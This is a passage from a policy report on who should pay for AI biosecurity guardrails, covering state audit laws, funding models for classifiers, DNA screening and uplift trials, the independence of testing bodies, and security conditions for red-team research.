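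The timing is awkward because Illinois's first audits can begin on the same day as California's deadline. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent audits exists yet. CCIA has an interest in delay, but its concern about the shortage of experts is reasonable. Public money could pay for training auditors and for secure places for them to work. The Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers is another risk.

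The company usually pays the auditor under both states' laws. Under the text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated auditor may accept a reasonable market fee, but the payment may not depend on the result. This rules out an obvious bribe, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay the fee from a levy on companies, which would still bear the cost but would not choose who examined them.

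Under SB 813, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may also consider whether the company had an audit that met the state's standards. Such an audit can help the company's defense, but it doesn't settle the case. Illinois gives victims no new right to sue, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

### Matching guardrails to funders

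No single funding method suits every guardrail. Who should pay depends partly on whether a company can capture the benefit, whether the work needs secret information, whether the tester must be independent, and whether others can use the results.

| Work | Can a company capture the benefit? | Does it need secret information? | Must the tester be independent? | Will results be shared? | Best way to pay |
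|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for commercial models | Largely | Some threat information | Yes | Test results, but few design details | Companies pay under a rule, and public testers check |
| Safety of open-weight models | Hardly at all | Rarely at first | Yes | Yes | Grants, then a purchase commitment |
| Guardrails for design tools | Rarely | For the most dangerous uses | Yes | Methods yes, sensitive data no | Grants and shared services |
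| DNA screening | Only partly | Yes, for some threats | Yes | Software yes, weaknesses no | Suppliers pay for checks, and public money supports shared tools |
| Laboratory trials of uplift | Hardly at all | Sometimes | Yes | Main findings, but not sensitive methods | A pooled fund that an independent body controls |

Companies should pay for their own classifiers, which are cheap to run and protect a product they sell. The government can help most by providing threat information and tests that customers can trust.

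Safeguards for open-weight models need the most public support because a developer that gives away its model earns nothing directly from making it harder to alter. Grants make sense while researchers are still looking for a method that works. If a method starts to withstand serious red teaming, a BioShield-style contract could pay for turning it into reliable software and keeping it up to date.

Guardrails for biological design tools need both grants and government testing. University developers can't recover their costs, so grants could pay for safer training data and a shared service for vetting users. A government laboratory would be better placed to test the most dangerous capabilities, because even a description of what to look for may be sensitive. If developers had to pay for this themselves, some would probably release their tools with no guardrails at all.

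DNA suppliers can pay for routine screening if a law requires their competitors to do the same. They have less reason to maintain free screening software for everyone or to look for its weaknesses, so those tasks suit public or philanthropic money.

Laboratory trials are a good use for a levy, because every large developer can use the findings. Two trials a year at $8 million each would cost $16 million a year, or $2 million per developer if eight shared the cost equally. An independent body should choose the research team and decide what to publish, so that no developer could withhold an unwelcome result.

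### How three sets of recommendations compare

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense comes closest to this division of work in its proposals for shared infrastructure. It also wants tools that mark and trace AI-generated sequences, which would help investigators but earn model developers little. But its July 2026 update sets no budget and does not specify which items companies should pay for.

CSIS recommends that the US centre evaluate leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from other federal agencies and foreign AI safety institutes. This makes sense because few developers of these tools can afford specialist testers. CSIS also wants a standard screening system that uses AI to judge what the sequences customers order might do. Building one shared system would cost less than having each supplier build its own.

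Sherwood-Randall and colleagues rely more on legal duties. They would require companies to test advanced models for biological risks before release and monitor misuse afterwards. They would also reward good practice, such as independent audits and strong red teaming, with tax credits, preference in government purchasing, protection from liability, and priority access to federal testing facilities.

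Some of these rewards are better value than others. A tax credit would pay companies for classifiers they already run. Preference in government purchasing costs the government less and gives a company a commercial reason to exceed the minimum. Protection from liability is riskier, because a weak audit could then excuse a company from paying for harm it should have prevented. California's rule, which lets a court weigh the audit, seems safer.

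A proposed early-warning trust fund would spend public money more conventionally, through matching grants to state and local governments for disease monitoring. Emergency funding would start automatically when certain conditions were met. The fund is for general biodefence, but a similar design could also help guardrails, because multi-year funding would let a testing centre keep its specialists.

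### Independence from companies and from politicians

OpenAI and Anthropic account for two-thirds of the announced backing for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, counting their free credits at face value. This is a modest concern while the Lab works on general biodefence, because it will not be judging the companies' products. But the credits may lead its scientists to use the two companies' models when another would suit the work better.

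The conflict would become serious if the Lab began testing guardrails, because it might then have to criticise the companies whose models and computing it relied on. In its launch text, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government promises a scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and the third sector, but leaves the details for later and gives no rules on conflicts of interest.

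Such rules can be simple. The companies could commit their credits for a fixed period, with no right to withdraw them over a critical finding. The Lab could keep the right to publish without the companies' approval, and leave tests of their models to the AI Security Institute. It could also disclose where its senior staff and advisers recently worked. People move between government and AI companies quite often. For example, Matt Clifford, who welcomed the Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to Reid. That is not evidence of anything improper, but disclosure would let outsiders judge such links.

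Public money does not guarantee independence. In April 2026 the White House removed the US testing centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. The publication Transformer reported that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

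Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim about reporting lines is therefore less certain than the departures and the halt in publication.

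Some people think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money by placing it closer to the president. That might help if the White House acted on the centre's findings, but customers, researchers and Congress would not benefit from findings they never saw. A government has its own conflict of interest when it both promotes an industry and controls what its testers publish.

Besides authorising more money, Obernolte's bill would write the centre's duties into law and make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. Congress could go further by giving the director a fixed term and setting deadlines for publishing results, with redactions only for security reasons. It could also pay a second, non-government group to repeat some of the tests. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them, so these evaluators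 are not a full substitute for the centre.

### Keeping the research itself safe

Research on guardrails can create new dangers. A red team's working attacks would help a real attacker, and a dataset built to train a classifier to block dangerous material could be used to train another model on that material. Funders of this research are responsible for how people store and share such attacks and datasets.

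Grant conditions are a practical way to control the risk. Before releasing money, a funder can ask whether harmless stand-ins would answer the research question. If they wouldn't, it can require researchers to keep sensitive material in a secure computing environment, limit access to named staff and report any loss quickly. Payment could depend on compliance, as it does under the new US policy on DNA purchases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want compliance with biosafety and biosecurity rules to be a condition of all federal research funding.

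Grants should pay for the security measures they require. Otherwise the conditions would favour large institutions, and a small group with a good idea might not apply.

Some grant rules discourage researchers from restricting access to sensitive data. Britain's programme for datasets and automated laboratories pays the full cost only if the results are openly accessible. This rule makes sense for most science, but a biology team with sensitive data would have to choose between full funding and keeping the data restricted. An exception for data at the higher Biosecurity Data Levels would solve this.

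Publishing red-team studies needs similar care, and funders could adopt a rule that California's SB 813 sets for auditors' annual reports. An auditor may remove details to protect public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If researchers did the same, readers would know that something was missing, and an authorised reviewer could later check whether the researchers had a good reason to withhold it.

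Grant conditions bind only the people who accept the grants. A privately funded group could do the same research with fewer precautions, and a company could keep its most dangerous test results on poorly protected computers. The law therefore has to require those groups to handle such research and results securely.
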